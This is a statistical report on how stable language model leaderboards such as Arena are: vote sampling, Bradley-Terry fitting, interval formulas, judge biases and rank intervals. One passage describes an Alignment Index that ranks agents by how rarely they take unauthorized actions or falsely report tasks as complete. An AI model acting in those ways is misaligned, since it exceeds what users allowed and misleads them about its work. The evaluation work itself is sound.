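# The statistical stability of language model rankings across prompts, judges and submissions

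## How language models are ranked and where error enters

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt, and a leaderboard is a public table that ranks such models from best to worst. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, call open voting platforms a gold standard for measuring models by human preference, and note that leading developers use them to evaluate and design new models. But any leaderboard is based on a limited number of comparisons, so the order might have been different if other people had voted, if the questions had been worded differently, or if a developer had entered another version of its model. How much the order would change depends partly on how the ranking was produced.

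### Three ways to produce a ranking

Arena, the best-known voting platform, ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads two answers from models whose names the site hides, and picks the better one. The mix of prompts and judges therefore depends on who visits that day and what they ask.

Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench use a language model as the judge instead of a visitor, and a fixed list of prompts instead of the visitor's own. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions. Its judge compares each model's answer with a reference model's answer to the same instruction, and the benchmark ranks models by the share of these comparisons they win. Arena-Hard works in much the same way, and its first version used 500 difficult prompts drawn from Arena's own traffic. MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions, and its judge can either compare two answers or score a single answer out of ten. Without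 voters to recruit, a developer can rank a new model in an afternoon, but the ranking depends on one judge's preferences and one list of prompts.

The simplest static benchmarks use an answer key or a code test instead of a judge's opinion. Every model answers the same items, a program checks the answers against the key or runs the code the model wrote, and the benchmark ranks the models by percentage correct. Answer keys contain mistakes too, so the scores can still be wrong.

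Much of the evidence on stability concerns Arena, because it releases some of its votes and its ranking code. Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. The research collective LMSYS gave it its own site, lmarena.ai, in September 2024 (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). The project became a company, LMArena, in spring 2025 and shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. By June 2026 the platform had more than 700 million conversations, 82 million votes and 10 million monthly visitors, according to Arena's *$100M in eight months*. It runs separate tables for search, web development, images, video and agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks). Its text table of November 22, 2026, covers 427 models and 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

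Arena does not pay its voters. Its revenue comes from AI developers and other businesses, which have been able to buy evaluations based on the voters' feedback since September 2025. Arena (2026) put its annualized revenue at $100 million in June 2026. HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reported that investors added $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January. Because Arena sells services to some of the companies whose products it ranks, the rules on who may enter, and how often, matter more than they would in a university project, though these sales are not evidence that the votes are skewed.

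### From one vote to a place in the table

Suppose a visitor asks Arena for a polite letter to a landlord. Arena draws two models and sends the request to both. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, at least one of the two must be publicly available, and publicly available models usually have equal chances of being drawn, with some adjustments. The visitor compares the letters and votes for one, calls a tie or rejects both. The site reveals the models' names after the vote, according to Arena's *How It Works*. Arena's *FAQ* states that the ranking excludes votes cast after the names are revealed and votes in the mode where visitors choose the two models themselves.

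Arena then removes some votes. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes filters that remove battles in which an answer revealed the model's identity, and votes from people whose voting pattern is statistically anomalous. The remaining votes are used to fit a Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one language model beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. The fitting procedure estimates the set of scores that best accounts for all the votes at once. In the version that Huang and colleagues analyse, a win counts as two matches with the same result, and a tie as one win and one loss. The vote on the letter to the landlord therefore raises one model's score very slightly and lowers the other's. It also changes, by even less, the scores of models that have been compared with either of them.

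Until December 2023, Arena used Elo ratings, the chess method, which adjusts two scores after each match and so lets the order of the matches affect the result. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that switching to Bradley-Terry made the ratings significantly more stable. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a test of several rating systems against votes that the researchers had withheld. Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports, tended to give the most consistent results, especially when some models had played many more matches than others. Bradley-Terry could also be accurate, but only when the models had played similar numbers of matches. Arena now reweights the votes to compensate for uneven sampling. This can remove the resulting bias, but a model with few votes still has an uncertain score.

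Arena lists a new model only after it has at least 1,000 votes, and typically more. The model's rank is its position among all models sorted by score.

### What a gap in points means

Arena prints its scores on a scale from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Write "gap" for model A's score minus model B's. The chance that A beats B is then

1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)).

For a gap of 20 points, the exponent is −0.05 and 10^−0.05 is about 0.891, so the higher-rated model's chance of winning is 1/1.891, or 52.9%. A tie counts as half a win in these figures.

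| Gap in points | Chance that the higher-scoring model wins | Expected result over 1,000 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% | 514 to 486 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 529 to 471 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 571 to 429 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 640 to 360 |

The formula uses only the gap between two models' scores, so the level of the scale is a convention. In the version that Huang and colleagues studied, Arena had fixed the score of an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 and set the other scores relative to it.

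On November 22, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text table with 1,527 points, 7 more than Gemini 4 Argon. With that lead, an average Arena voter comparing answers from the two models would prefer Carbon's about 51.0% of the time. The model in fifteenth place, 34 points behind Carbon, would win 45% of votes against it. Even Granite 4.1 8B, a small model with 1,305 points, should win about 22%. In the table for software prompts (Arena, 2026), first and second place were one point apart, which gives the leader a 50.1% chance of winning a vote between them.

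### Scores, ranks and their uncertainty

A score estimates a model's strength, while a rank is one plus the number of models with a higher score. A small difference in score can therefore mean a large difference in rank. The top fifteen places in the text table fall within those 34 points. Gemini 4 Neon and Meta's Muse Wonder both had 1,512 points after rounding, but held third and fourth place. A model can also lose a rank without any change in its own score when a higher-scoring model is added.

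Statisticians express the margin of error in a score as a confidence interval. A 95% interval comes from a procedure whose ranges would contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Suppose one model wins 510 of 1,000 votes against another. The standard margin is 3.1 percentage points either way, so its true share of the vote could plausibly be anywhere from 47.9% to 54.1%. In points, that runs from 15 behind to 29 ahead. This range is too wide to establish a true lead of 7 points, and narrowing the margin to one percentage point would take about 9,600 votes between the same two models. Arena pools votes against many opponents, so its intervals need a more elaborate calculation. The same reasoning applies to static benchmarks. A model that answers 90% of 500 items correctly has an interval from about 87% to 93%, if one treats the items as a random sample of the questions that could have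 been asked.

The bootstrap estimates a margin of error by resampling the votes. Each round draws votes at random from the original 1,000, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new list also has 1,000 entries. Some votes will appear two or three times and others not at all. The ranking is then recomputed from the new list, and the process is repeated several hundred times. The middle 95% of a model's resulting scores forms its interval, and the same results show how often each model finished first. Arena now calculates its intervals from a formula, which is faster. Both methods use only the votes already collected, so neither corrects a bias that all the votes share, such as a preference for long answers.

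Comparing two whole rankings requires a different measure, usually Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of model pairs in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly reversed rankings, and near 0 for unrelated ones. In a long table, tau can hide large differences at the top. The 427 models in Arena's text table form 90,951 pairs. Reversing the order of the top fifteen models changes only 105 of those pairs and lowers tau from 1 to 0.998. A study can therefore report almost perfect agreement between two rankings even when the best model in one is fifteenth in the other.

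Since November 2025, Arena has published a rank spread beside each model's raw rank. The spread gives the best and worst ranks the model could have, given all the models' confidence intervals. It shows how uncertainty in the scores affects the ranks, but leaves out any uncertainty that the intervals don't include.

### Four places where error enters

Those intervals account for one source of error, the sample of votes. Different visitors on a different day would have produced somewhat different counts, and the effect is largest for models with few votes. When Arena overhauled its data pipeline in January 2026 and applied its filters more consistently, the rankings barely moved overall, but Arena warned of larger fluctuations for models and tables with less data. More votes reduce this error slowly, since halving the margin of error takes four times as many.

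Prompts are also a sample, and their mix can change while the models stay the same. In March 2026 Arena began converting a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and on May 12 it began counting the resulting votes. These battles included earlier conversation and had a larger share of longer and harder requests, coding and instruction following. Arena told readers to expect slight shifts in scores. The choice of prompts also matters within a single archive. Arena's "Expert" category, which makes up 5.5% of all prompts, separates the models more sharply than the full set does. The prompts on a fixed test do not change, but someone still chose the items and their wording from many that would have served as well.

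Judges are influenced by things other than the quality of an answer. In the votes from converted chats, Arena found that judges preferred the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry fit. Each term removes only the average effect, so if some models benefit more than others from being on the left, that difference remains in their scores. Automated judges may also be biased, and replacing one can change the ranking. In October 2026, Arena replaced simple rules with a language model for deciding which of an agent's failed computer commands were the agent's own fault. It changed the scoring formula at the same time, and many models moved in the ranking.

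Someone then decides which models and scores to publish. Developers may test several unreleased variants on Arena under code names and see the results privately, and only a variant that they release gets a public score. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, an error known as selection bias, and critics of Arena have disputed how much this distorts its table. The choice of which settings to list is less contentious but also affects the table. In the November text table, Claude Opus 4.6 is seventh at its "High" setting and thirteenth, 7 points lower, without that label. Claude Opus 4.7 also has two entries 7 points apart, which is as large as the gap between first and second place.

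### Stability and validity

A ranking is stable if a new round of voting, a new set of prompts or a different judge would produce the same order. It is valid for a given reader if it measures what that reader cares about. Most research on rankings concerns stability, which is easier to study because resampling and repetition need no outside standard of quality.

A ranking can be highly repeatable and still mislead. Until it changed the formula in September 2026, Arena scored the "steerability" of agents by whether they fixed a mistake right after a user corrected them. A model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and a model that got the task right the first time earned none. Millions more sessions would have made that ranking more precise but no better at showing which agent needs the least correction. A change that makes a ranking more repeatable can also alter what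 it measures. The votes from converted chats narrowed Arena's confidence intervals and settled the ranks faster, but they also changed the mix of tasks that the scores describe.

A model's rank also depends on which table the reader consults. In October 2026 Arena launched an Alignment Index, which ranks agents by how rarely they take unauthorized actions, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely report a task as complete. *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary version and Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth. In the text table of November 22, Opus 5.5 is fifth and no OpenAI model is in the top fifteen. Even if both rankings stayed the same with a new sample of data, a company looking for an agent that stays within its instructions would learn little from the text table.

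## What the confidence interval on an arena score covers

A confidence interval on an arena score is only useful if the same votes always produce the same score. The Elo ratings that Arena used until December 2023 did not meet this condition. After every match, they change by

K × (result − expected result).

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The 400-point formula gives the expected result, and the constant K sets the size of each step.

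Suppose models A and B both start at 1000, K is 32, and each model wins once. A wins the first match. Its expected result was 0.5, so it gains 16 points and B loses 16. B then wins the second. At 984 against 1016, B's expected result was only 0.454, so it gains 32 × 0.546, or 17.5 points. A ends at 998.5 and B at 1001.5. If B had won first, the final scores would be reversed, so the model that won last ranks higher even though the two have identical records.

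Collecting more votes does not solve this problem. If a model of constant strength plays evenly matched opponents whose ratings stay fixed, and K is 32, its rating still fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 53 points after a million matches. Setting K to 4 reduces this to about 19 points, but a new model then takes much longer to reach its proper level. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reported this kind of volatility in single Elo runs on language models, whose skill does not change between matches.

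LMSYS noticed the variability soon after launch. It first tried tuning K, then shuffled the votes into 1,000 different orders and computed its scores from all of them. This made the scores stable, but the confidence intervals, taken from the same shuffles, were too wide because they reflected the noise of a single Elo run. Chess ratings need running updates because players improve or decline, but most of LMSYS's models were static and it had every vote on file, so it could fit all the votes together.

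### Fitting all the votes at once

With θ for a model's unknown strength, the Bradley-Terry chance that A beats B is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θA − θB)).

For each vote, let y be 1 if A won, 0 if B won, and ½ if the visitor called a tie. The fitting procedure looks for the strengths that maximise the log-likelihood, which is the sum over all votes of

y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p).

The order of the votes does not affect this sum. If A and B win once each, the sum is log p + log(1 − p), which is largest when p is ½, so A and B get equal scores.

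Counting a tie as half a win and half a loss is a convention that affects the gaps between scores. Suppose A wins 40 votes out of 100, loses 25 and ties 35. With ties as half-wins, A's share is 57.5%, which puts it about 53 points ahead. Without the ties, A wins 40 of 65 votes, or 61.5%, and leads by about 82 points. Huang and colleagues describe a rule that doubles every count in the half-win rule, so it gives the same scores. But a formula that treated the doubled total as the number of independent votes would make the intervals 29% too narrow.

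Published accounts disagree about how to convert strengths into points. Huang and colleagues multiply by 400, as does Arena in a post on extensions of the model, and both use natural logarithms for the strengths. With that factor, a 400-point lead would mean odds of 2.7 to one, but the scale is supposed to give ten to one. The Arena code reproduced in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) has a scale of 400 and a base of 10, so the correct factor for natural-log strengths is 400/ln 10, or about 173.7. *CoArena* (2026), which describes a ranking of agents that operate computers, and *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French arena Compar:IA, both use this factor. A model's score is then a constant plus 173.7 times its strength θ.

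### Uneven sampling and the interval formula

Arena does not show all pairs of models equally often. New models start with few votes, retired ones stop receiving them, and the site may show leading models more often. If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, this uneven sampling would affect only the precision of the scores. Because the model is an approximation, the best-fitting scores also depend on which pairs receive the most votes. LMSYS therefore proposed dividing each vote's term in the log-likelihood by the probability of drawing that pair, so that every pair counts equally in the fit.

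Arena introduced an improved version of this reweighting in July 2025. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) states that scores remain unbiased however the site sets the sampling probabilities. That is a reasonable claim about the choice of pairs, but reweighting pairs doesn't correct for who votes or what they ask. Reweighting also makes scores less precise. Suppose a model has 9,000 votes against one opponent and 1,000 against another of similar strength. If both opponents count equally, the 10,000 votes give about the same precision as 3,600 evenly divided ones. After the change, Arena saw wider intervals, and more models had intervals that overlapped.

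Arena also replaced the bootstrap with its interval formula that month, after checking that the two gave very similar results. Its open-source package Arena-Rank, which calculates all the public tables, contains the new method. Statisticians call this type of formula a sandwich estimator, because it has the form

H⁻¹ V H⁻¹.

H is the curvature of the log-likelihood, or how quickly the fit gets worse as the scores move away from their best values. V measures how much individual votes differ in how they would shift the scores. If the Bradley-Terry model is right, V equals H and the sandwich formula reduces to H⁻¹. If the model is wrong, the formula still gives the correct spread for the best-fitting scores in a large sample of independent votes. But those scores may mispredict the results between two particular language models, and the interval doesn't account for that error.

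LMSYS tested the formula on simulated votes. The intervals contained the true scores about as often as they should, regardless of the number of models. However, the simulated votes came from a Bradley-Terry model, so the test checked the arithmetic but not whether real votes follow that model.

The choice of which models to pair can also depend on earlier votes. LMSYS designed a rule that picks the pairs expected to narrow the intervals fastest. In its simulations, random sampling needed 54% more votes than this rule to estimate the win rates of individual pairs, but only 5% more to estimate the scores. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that such sampling changes how the errors in different comparisons are correlated, which matters for any interval on the gap between two models.

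### How many votes it takes to separate two models

A simple case gives a useful approximation to the formula. Suppose a model plays n matches against opponents of nearly equal strength, whose scores are already known. Each vote is close to a coin toss and contributes p(1 − p), or about ¼, to the curvature H. The standard error of θ is then 1/√(n/4), or 2/√n. Multiplying by 173.7 gives a standard error in points of

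347 / √n.

A model with 1,000 votes, the minimum for a listing, has a standard error of 11 points and a 95% interval of about ±21.5 points. That interval is wider than the distance between first and fifteenth place in the November text table. The margin falls to 6.8 points with 10,000 votes and 2.2 with 100,000. If Arena's 9.2 million text votes were spread evenly over its 427 models, each model would have about 43,000 votes and a margin of 3.3 points. Votes on lopsided matches are less informative, and at odds of ten to one, a vote contributes only a third as much information as one between equally matched models.

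The example output that Arena published with Arena-Rank provides a check on the scale factor. It gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a margin of 6.46 points, which corresponds to about 11,000 votes by this approximation. With a factor of 400, the same margin would require 59,000 votes, or 43% of all the votes in a file that covers 53 models.

For two models that play each other directly, the standard error of the gap is also about 347/√n, where n is the number of votes between them. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no gap. For such a test to detect a real gap 80% of the time, the gap must be 2.80 standard errors, so the number of votes needed is

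(2.80 × 347 / gap)².

If the two models play only other opponents, their separate errors add up, and each of them needs twice that number.

| True gap in points | Votes needed between the two models | Votes needed by each model against others |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,400 | 4,700 |
| 10 | 9,500 | 19,000 |
| 7 | 19,000 | 39,000 |
| 5 | 38,000 | 76,000 |
| 1 | 950,000 | 1.9 million |

These figures assume no ties. If 35% of votes are ties and each counts as half a win, the results vary less and the number of votes needed falls by about a third. Confirming the 7-point lead at the top of the text table would still take about 12,000 direct votes, and confirming the one-point lead in the table for software prompts would take more than 600,000.

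### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that votes are independent, that all voters are equally reliable, that a single strength score describes each model, that the mix of users and prompts stays the same, and that the model behind each name does not change. None of these assumptions is quite true of Arena, and collecting more votes corrects only some of the resulting errors.

Votes are not independent if the same person casts many of them. By January 2024 Arena had about 243,000 votes from 90,000 people, an average of 2.7 each. Someone who dislikes long answers will tend to vote against them, so ten votes from that person are less informative than one vote from each of ten people. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of votes per person and ρ is the correlation between votes by the same person. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations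 Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the formula to test prompts written from shared templates. For groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. With those values, 10,000 arena votes would be worth about 5,300 independent ones, and the interval should be 38% wider than one that treats all the votes as independent.

More votes fix this problem only if they come from new people. With 1,000 voters and a correlation of 0.1 between votes by the same person, the data can't provide more information than 10,000 independent votes, however often each person votes. Repeated prompts cause a similar problem, which Arena reduced in July 2025 by limiting how many votes it keeps on the most common prompts. This filter removes about 10% of all votes.

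*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that Arena's results vary more than independent votes would. The variance was 1.71 times as large in 1.8 million votes from April 2023 to August 2024, and 1.13 times as large in a smaller release from 2025. If those ratios applied equally to every score, the intervals would need to be 31% and 6% wider. Repeat voters are only one possible cause, since changes in the prompts would also increase the variance. *CoArena* accounts for repeat voters by grouping votes by judge before applying the sandwich formula. *What Wins a Vote?* resamples individual battles, and warns that resampling whole weeks does not replace grouping by user. The basic Arena-Rank example loads only the names of the two models and the winner, so its intervals cannot account for repeat voters.

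The assumption that each model has a single strength is hardest to defend for closely related models. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, which corresponds to a lead of 105 points. The expected share based on the two models' results against shared opponents was 60.3%, or a lead of 73 points. Bakshi and colleagues found the same pattern across Arena's archive. Excluding ties, votes between two versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley-Terry predicts. The figure was 1.26 for different sizes of one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. This is plausibly because near-copies differ in only a few respects, so the model that is better in those respects wins more consistently.

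This error does not shrink as votes against other models accumulate, which matters to a developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, the predicted win rate stayed about 2.5 percentage points off however many of these indirect votes there were. About 260 direct votes between the two versions brought the typical error down to 3 percentage points, and more would reduce it further. The effect on the ranking is small. Correcting for the error changed no model's score by more than 8 points, and no pair of related models changed places. The error is also smaller under Arena's own rule for ties, which lowers the multiplier for two versions of one model from 1.37 to 1.19. A predicted gap of 20 points between versions would then be about 24 in direct votes.

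A single score for each model can also hide disagreement among users. Suppose 60% of voters prefer A to B eight times in ten, and the other 40% prefer it only three times in ten. A wins 60% of the votes overall and leads by about 70 points, but it would lead by 241 points in the larger group and trail by 147 in the smaller one. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single global ranking can systematically misrepresent such groups. Millions more votes from the same population would confirm the 70-point lead, even though it describes neither group. Separate rankings would show the difference, if the platform could identify each voter's group.

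A change in the mix of users or prompts can move scores substantially. LMSYS compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python and 53.3% of those on film recommendations. If an arena received only these two kinds of prompt, and the share of programming rose from 20% to 30%, GPT-4's lead would grow from 85 to 118 points. These figures are rough because the samples are small, but the shift is larger than the margin of error of almost any listed model. Collecting more votes gives a more precise average over the prompts that Arena receives, but it doesn't show how the models would score with a different group of users. LMSYS expected its own users to be mostly hobbyists and researchers. Arena's adjustment for the length and formatting of answers leaves the mix of users and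 prompts unchanged, so it doesn't solve this problem.

The model behind a name can change too. Until December 2023, LMSYS counted votes for the March and June versions of GPT-4 under one name. When it separated them, the March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152. LMSYS suggested that this might not be a real decline, since the users might have changed or the older version might have benefited from never having faced newer models. LMSYS brought the March version back, and after 1,000 new votes it was still doing well against other models.

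When two versions of a model share a name, their votes are pooled into one score that may be wrong for both. If a model has 10,000 votes and then becomes 20 points weaker, another 10,000 votes will lower its pooled score by only about 10 points, while the interval gets narrower. Starting a new count solves the problem but widens the interval. In July 2026 Arena limited Claude Fable 5's scores in four tables to votes cast since July 1. In August it switched the scores of two Cosmos3 image models from versions hosted by another company, fal.ai, to the models' native service. Arena can make such corrections only when it knows something has changed, and LMSYS warned in 2023 that companies may alter hosted models without notice.

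### Pairwise rankings and answer keys

Static benchmarks with an answer key avoid some of these problems because they score every model on the same items. In *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) compared this kind of scoring with pairwise comparison on three older datasets. They first ranked six to nine systems per dataset by scoring their outputs with standard measures such as accuracy. They then turned the same outputs into head-to-head matches, in which the output closer to the correct answer won, and fitted a Bradley-Terry model, counting ties as half-wins. No people voted, so any difference between the rankings came from the method.

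On Jigsaw, a test of detecting toxic comments, the rank correlation between Bradley-Terry scores and accuracy was −0.23, on the same scale as Kendall's tau. XGBoost, the least accurate of the nine programs, came first in the Bradley-Terry ranking. It always answered 0 or 1, while the other programs gave probabilities. When XGBoost was right, its answer was closer to the truth than, for example, another program's 0.9, so it won the match. After Levtsov and Ustalov rounded every program's answers to 0 or 1, the correlation rose to 0.93, even though 88% of the matches were now ties.

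The agreement was better on a text-generation test in which six systems rewrote passages to reverse their emotional tone. The Bradley-Terry ranking had a correlation of 0.89 with chrF, which measures how closely a text's character sequences match those of a reference. The researchers then damaged copies of the systems by adding long random strings to 5% of their outputs. The copies fell near the bottom on measures that average the number of errors, but the Bradley-Terry ranking stayed largely stable, because a disastrous answer loses one match, the same as a slightly worse answer. This stability is an advantage when rare failures are unimportant, but it is a serious fault for readers who worry about them.

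Levtsov and Ustalov recommend scoring against an answer key when quality is easy to define, because this generally needs less data, and using pairwise comparisons otherwise. Their evidence applies only indirectly to Arena. Most of the systems they tested predate modern chatbots, and they had to reconstruct the Jigsaw answer key from the majority verdict of the nine programs. Arena voters also judge text rather than probabilities.

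One of their experiments shows that a narrow interval doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. They added a copy of each of the nine Jigsaw programs with its answers rounded to 0 or 1, and checked whether each ranking put the originals above these overconfident copies. A perfect ranking would score 1, and the lowest possible score is 0.33. Ranking the programs by a standard measure of how well they separate toxic comments from harmless ones scored 0.90. The Bradley-Terry ranking scored between 0.33 and 0.34 in 95% of 1,000 random subsamples, so it consistently put almost every copy above the originals.

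## From intervals on scores to intervals on ranks

Arena publishes an interval for each model's score, but many readers want to know which model is best, and even correct score intervals do not show that. Suppose 20 models are equally good, each score has a margin of ±6 points, and the errors are independent. The interval for a model named in advance contains its true score 95% of the time, but the interval for whichever model finishes first does so only 60% of the time, because that model is the one with the luckiest sample of votes. Its score is 5.7 points too high on average.

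*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) discusses ways to correct this selection bias, which arises even when every developer enters a single model. One way is to widen all the intervals until they are all correct together in 95% of repeated samples, so that the winner's interval is correct too. With 20 models, the margin would grow from 6 points to 9.2. The paper's own method widens the winner's interval less when few models are close to the lead, and hardly at all when the winner is far ahead.

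Comparisons between models have a similar problem. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so if all 20 are equal, testing each pair at the 5% level will produce 9.5 false differences on average. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) therefore accepts an ordinary interval for a claim about a named pair, but requires a stated set of competitors and an error rate that covers all the comparisons for a claim about the winner. A company that has already shortlisted two models can run one test, but someone who looks at the table and then tests first place against second has chosen the pair because of its scores, and must account for the other comparisons.

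### Arena's rank spread

Arena's rank spread turns the score intervals into ranks by counting:

best rank = 1 + the number of models whose lower limit is above this model's upper limit

worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit

Here is the result for four models with margins of ±6.

| Model | Score | Score interval | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
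| A | 1500 | 1494 to 1506 | 1–2 |
| B | 1492 | 1486 to 1498 | 1–3 |
| C | 1484 | 1478 to 1490 | 2–3 |
| D | 1460 | 1454 to 1466 | 4 |

Model C's interval runs from 1478 to 1490. Only A's interval lies entirely above it, so C's best rank is 2. The intervals of A and B extend above 1478 but D's does not, so C's worst rank is 3.

Overlapping rank spreads do not show that two models are tied, although Arena wrote in the post that introduced the spread that "two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap". By that rule A and C are tied, since both could be second, but A's whole score interval is above C's. If their errors are independent, the 16-point gap between them is 3.7 standard errors, which would be very unlikely if the models were equal. A is second only if B is really the best model, and C is second only if it is really better than B, but these conditions can't both hold. The gap between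 two models' scores is a better way to compare them.

Score intervals can also mislead in the other direction. Two ±6 intervals separate only when the scores are more than 12 points apart. But if the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the margin on the gap is √(6² + 6²), or 8.5 points. Two models with scores of 1500 and 1490 therefore have overlapping intervals, even though the difference is significant at the 5% level. The margin on the gap is smaller still when the errors are positively correlated, as they usually are when two models answer the same questions. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 6 points.

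The 12-point rule is therefore too strict for a single pair of models and too lenient for a long table. Among 20 equal models with independent errors, at least one pair of intervals will fail to overlap by chance in about 38% of samples, and the rank spreads will then wrongly put one model above another. Dividing a 5% error rate equally among the 190 pairs would keep that risk below 5%, but it would raise the required gap to 15.8 points.

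### Rank intervals from pairwise tests

*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) builds rank intervals from tests of the gaps between models' scores. On a static benchmark, each test uses the difference between two models' scores on each item, which removes the effect of items that are hard for both. The test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a lead at least as large as the observed one if the leading model were not better.

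They then apply Holm's correction, a standard way to limit false findings across several tests. For a 95% interval on one model's rank in a table of M models, the steps are:

1. Test whether each of the other M − 1 models is better, and sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.025/(M − 1), the next with 0.025/(M − 2), and so on. Stop at the first p-value that is above its threshold.
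3. Add one to the number of p-values that passed. This is the model's best possible rank.
4. Repeat the tests to find which models are worse, and subtract the number that passed from M. This is its worst possible rank.

The thresholds start from 0.025 because each end of the interval gets half of the 5% error rate.

For model A in the table above, no other model has a higher score, so its best rank is 1. The p-values for the claims that D and C are worse than A are well below their thresholds. The p-value for B is 0.032, which is above the last threshold of 0.025. Two models are therefore worse than A, so its worst rank is 4 − 2 = 2. The other three intervals also match the rank spreads.

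If A had 1502 points, the two methods would disagree. The p-value for A's lead over B would fall to 0.010 and pass the Holm test, so A's Holm interval would contain only first place, while its rank spread would still be 1–2. Yet B's Holm interval would still include first place, because in the tests of which models are better than B, A's p-value is the smallest of three and must be below 0.0083.

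The two intervals can disagree because each has its own 5% error rate, which is called marginal coverage. In a table of 45 models, about two intervals could be wrong. Neuhof and Benjamini warn that marginal coverage is not enough for someone who picks a model after seeing the ranking. That reader needs simultaneous coverage, where all the intervals in the table are correct together in 95% of repeated samples. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* achieves this for large samples by first building simultaneous intervals for all the pairwise gaps. It then certifies a model as one of the top five, for example, if the worst rank in its interval is 5 or better.

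Neuhof and Benjamini also applied their marginal method to 45 models from a public release of Arena votes. The intervals matched Arena's rank spreads for 23 models, were wider for 21 and narrower for one. Both methods put Gemini 2.5 Pro alone in first place and found six models that could be second. Claude Sonnet 4's range changed the most, from 27–32 to 25–35. So the rank spread was a decent approximation in this table, although its error rate is not controlled.

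The thresholds explain why the results were so close. With 45 models, margins of ±6 and independent errors, Holm's correction requires a gap of 8.5 to 14.1 points, depending on how many p-values have already passed. The rank spread requires 12 points, which is inside that range. With the 427 models in Arena's November text table, the strictest Holm threshold would be about 16.7 points, so the rank spread is more likely to be too narrow for that table.

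### Why the bootstrap fails when models tie

A simpler way to get a rank interval is to rank the models in every bootstrap resample and keep the middle 95% of each model's ranks. Neuhof and Benjamini tested this in simulations with 10 or 30 models, some of which had the same true score. They counted an interval as correct only if it contained every rank that the tied models shared. For example, if three models tied for first, the interval for each of the three had to include ranks 1 to 3.

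Across settings with target levels from 90% to 98%, the bootstrap intervals were correct for 66% of models on average when there were ties, and for 98% when there were none. The intervals with Holm's correction were correct for 98% with ties and 99.9% without. They were also wider, and without ties they were wider than necessary.

The bootstrap fails because it treats chance differences in the original sample as real. Suppose ten models are equally good and one comes first because the questions happened to suit it. A new set of questions would put that model last one time in ten. But the bootstrap resamples the original questions, so the model almost never finishes last, and its interval leaves out ranks it could easily have had. Collecting more data doesn't solve this, because the model's chance lead and the variation between resamples shrink at the same rate. In the simulations with 30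 models and a 95% target, coverage when models were tied was about 57% with either 10 or 200 observations per model.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) get around the problem by using smaller resamples. If each resample contains m of the benchmark's N tasks, its scores vary more than scores on the full benchmark, so a small lucky lead no longer decides the order. To estimate how much the top score is inflated, they measure the inflation in the resamples and multiply it by √(m/N). They prove that this removes the main part of the bias as the benchmark grows, provided that m/N approaches zero.

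Real benchmarks are some way from that limit. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, Xu and colleagues drew 268 tasks at a time, which makes the resampled scores only 1.37 times as variable as the full ones. The better evidence for the method comes from benchmarks they simulated, modelled on SWE-bench Verified. The winner's score was 1.41 percentage points too high on average before the correction and 0.21 afterwards. They also ranked models on half of a real benchmark's tasks and scored them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

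In the SWE-bench Verified table from February 2026, two of the 173 systems tied for first place with 79.2%. They finished first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the third-placed system did so in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues estimated that the top score was 0.9 points too high. They argue that a new record should beat the old one by more than this inflation. Of the 13 records set in 2025, 7 did not. Using 80% rank intervals, they also identified a leading group of 13 systems whose order they could not determine from the test. With 95% intervals, the group grows to 24.

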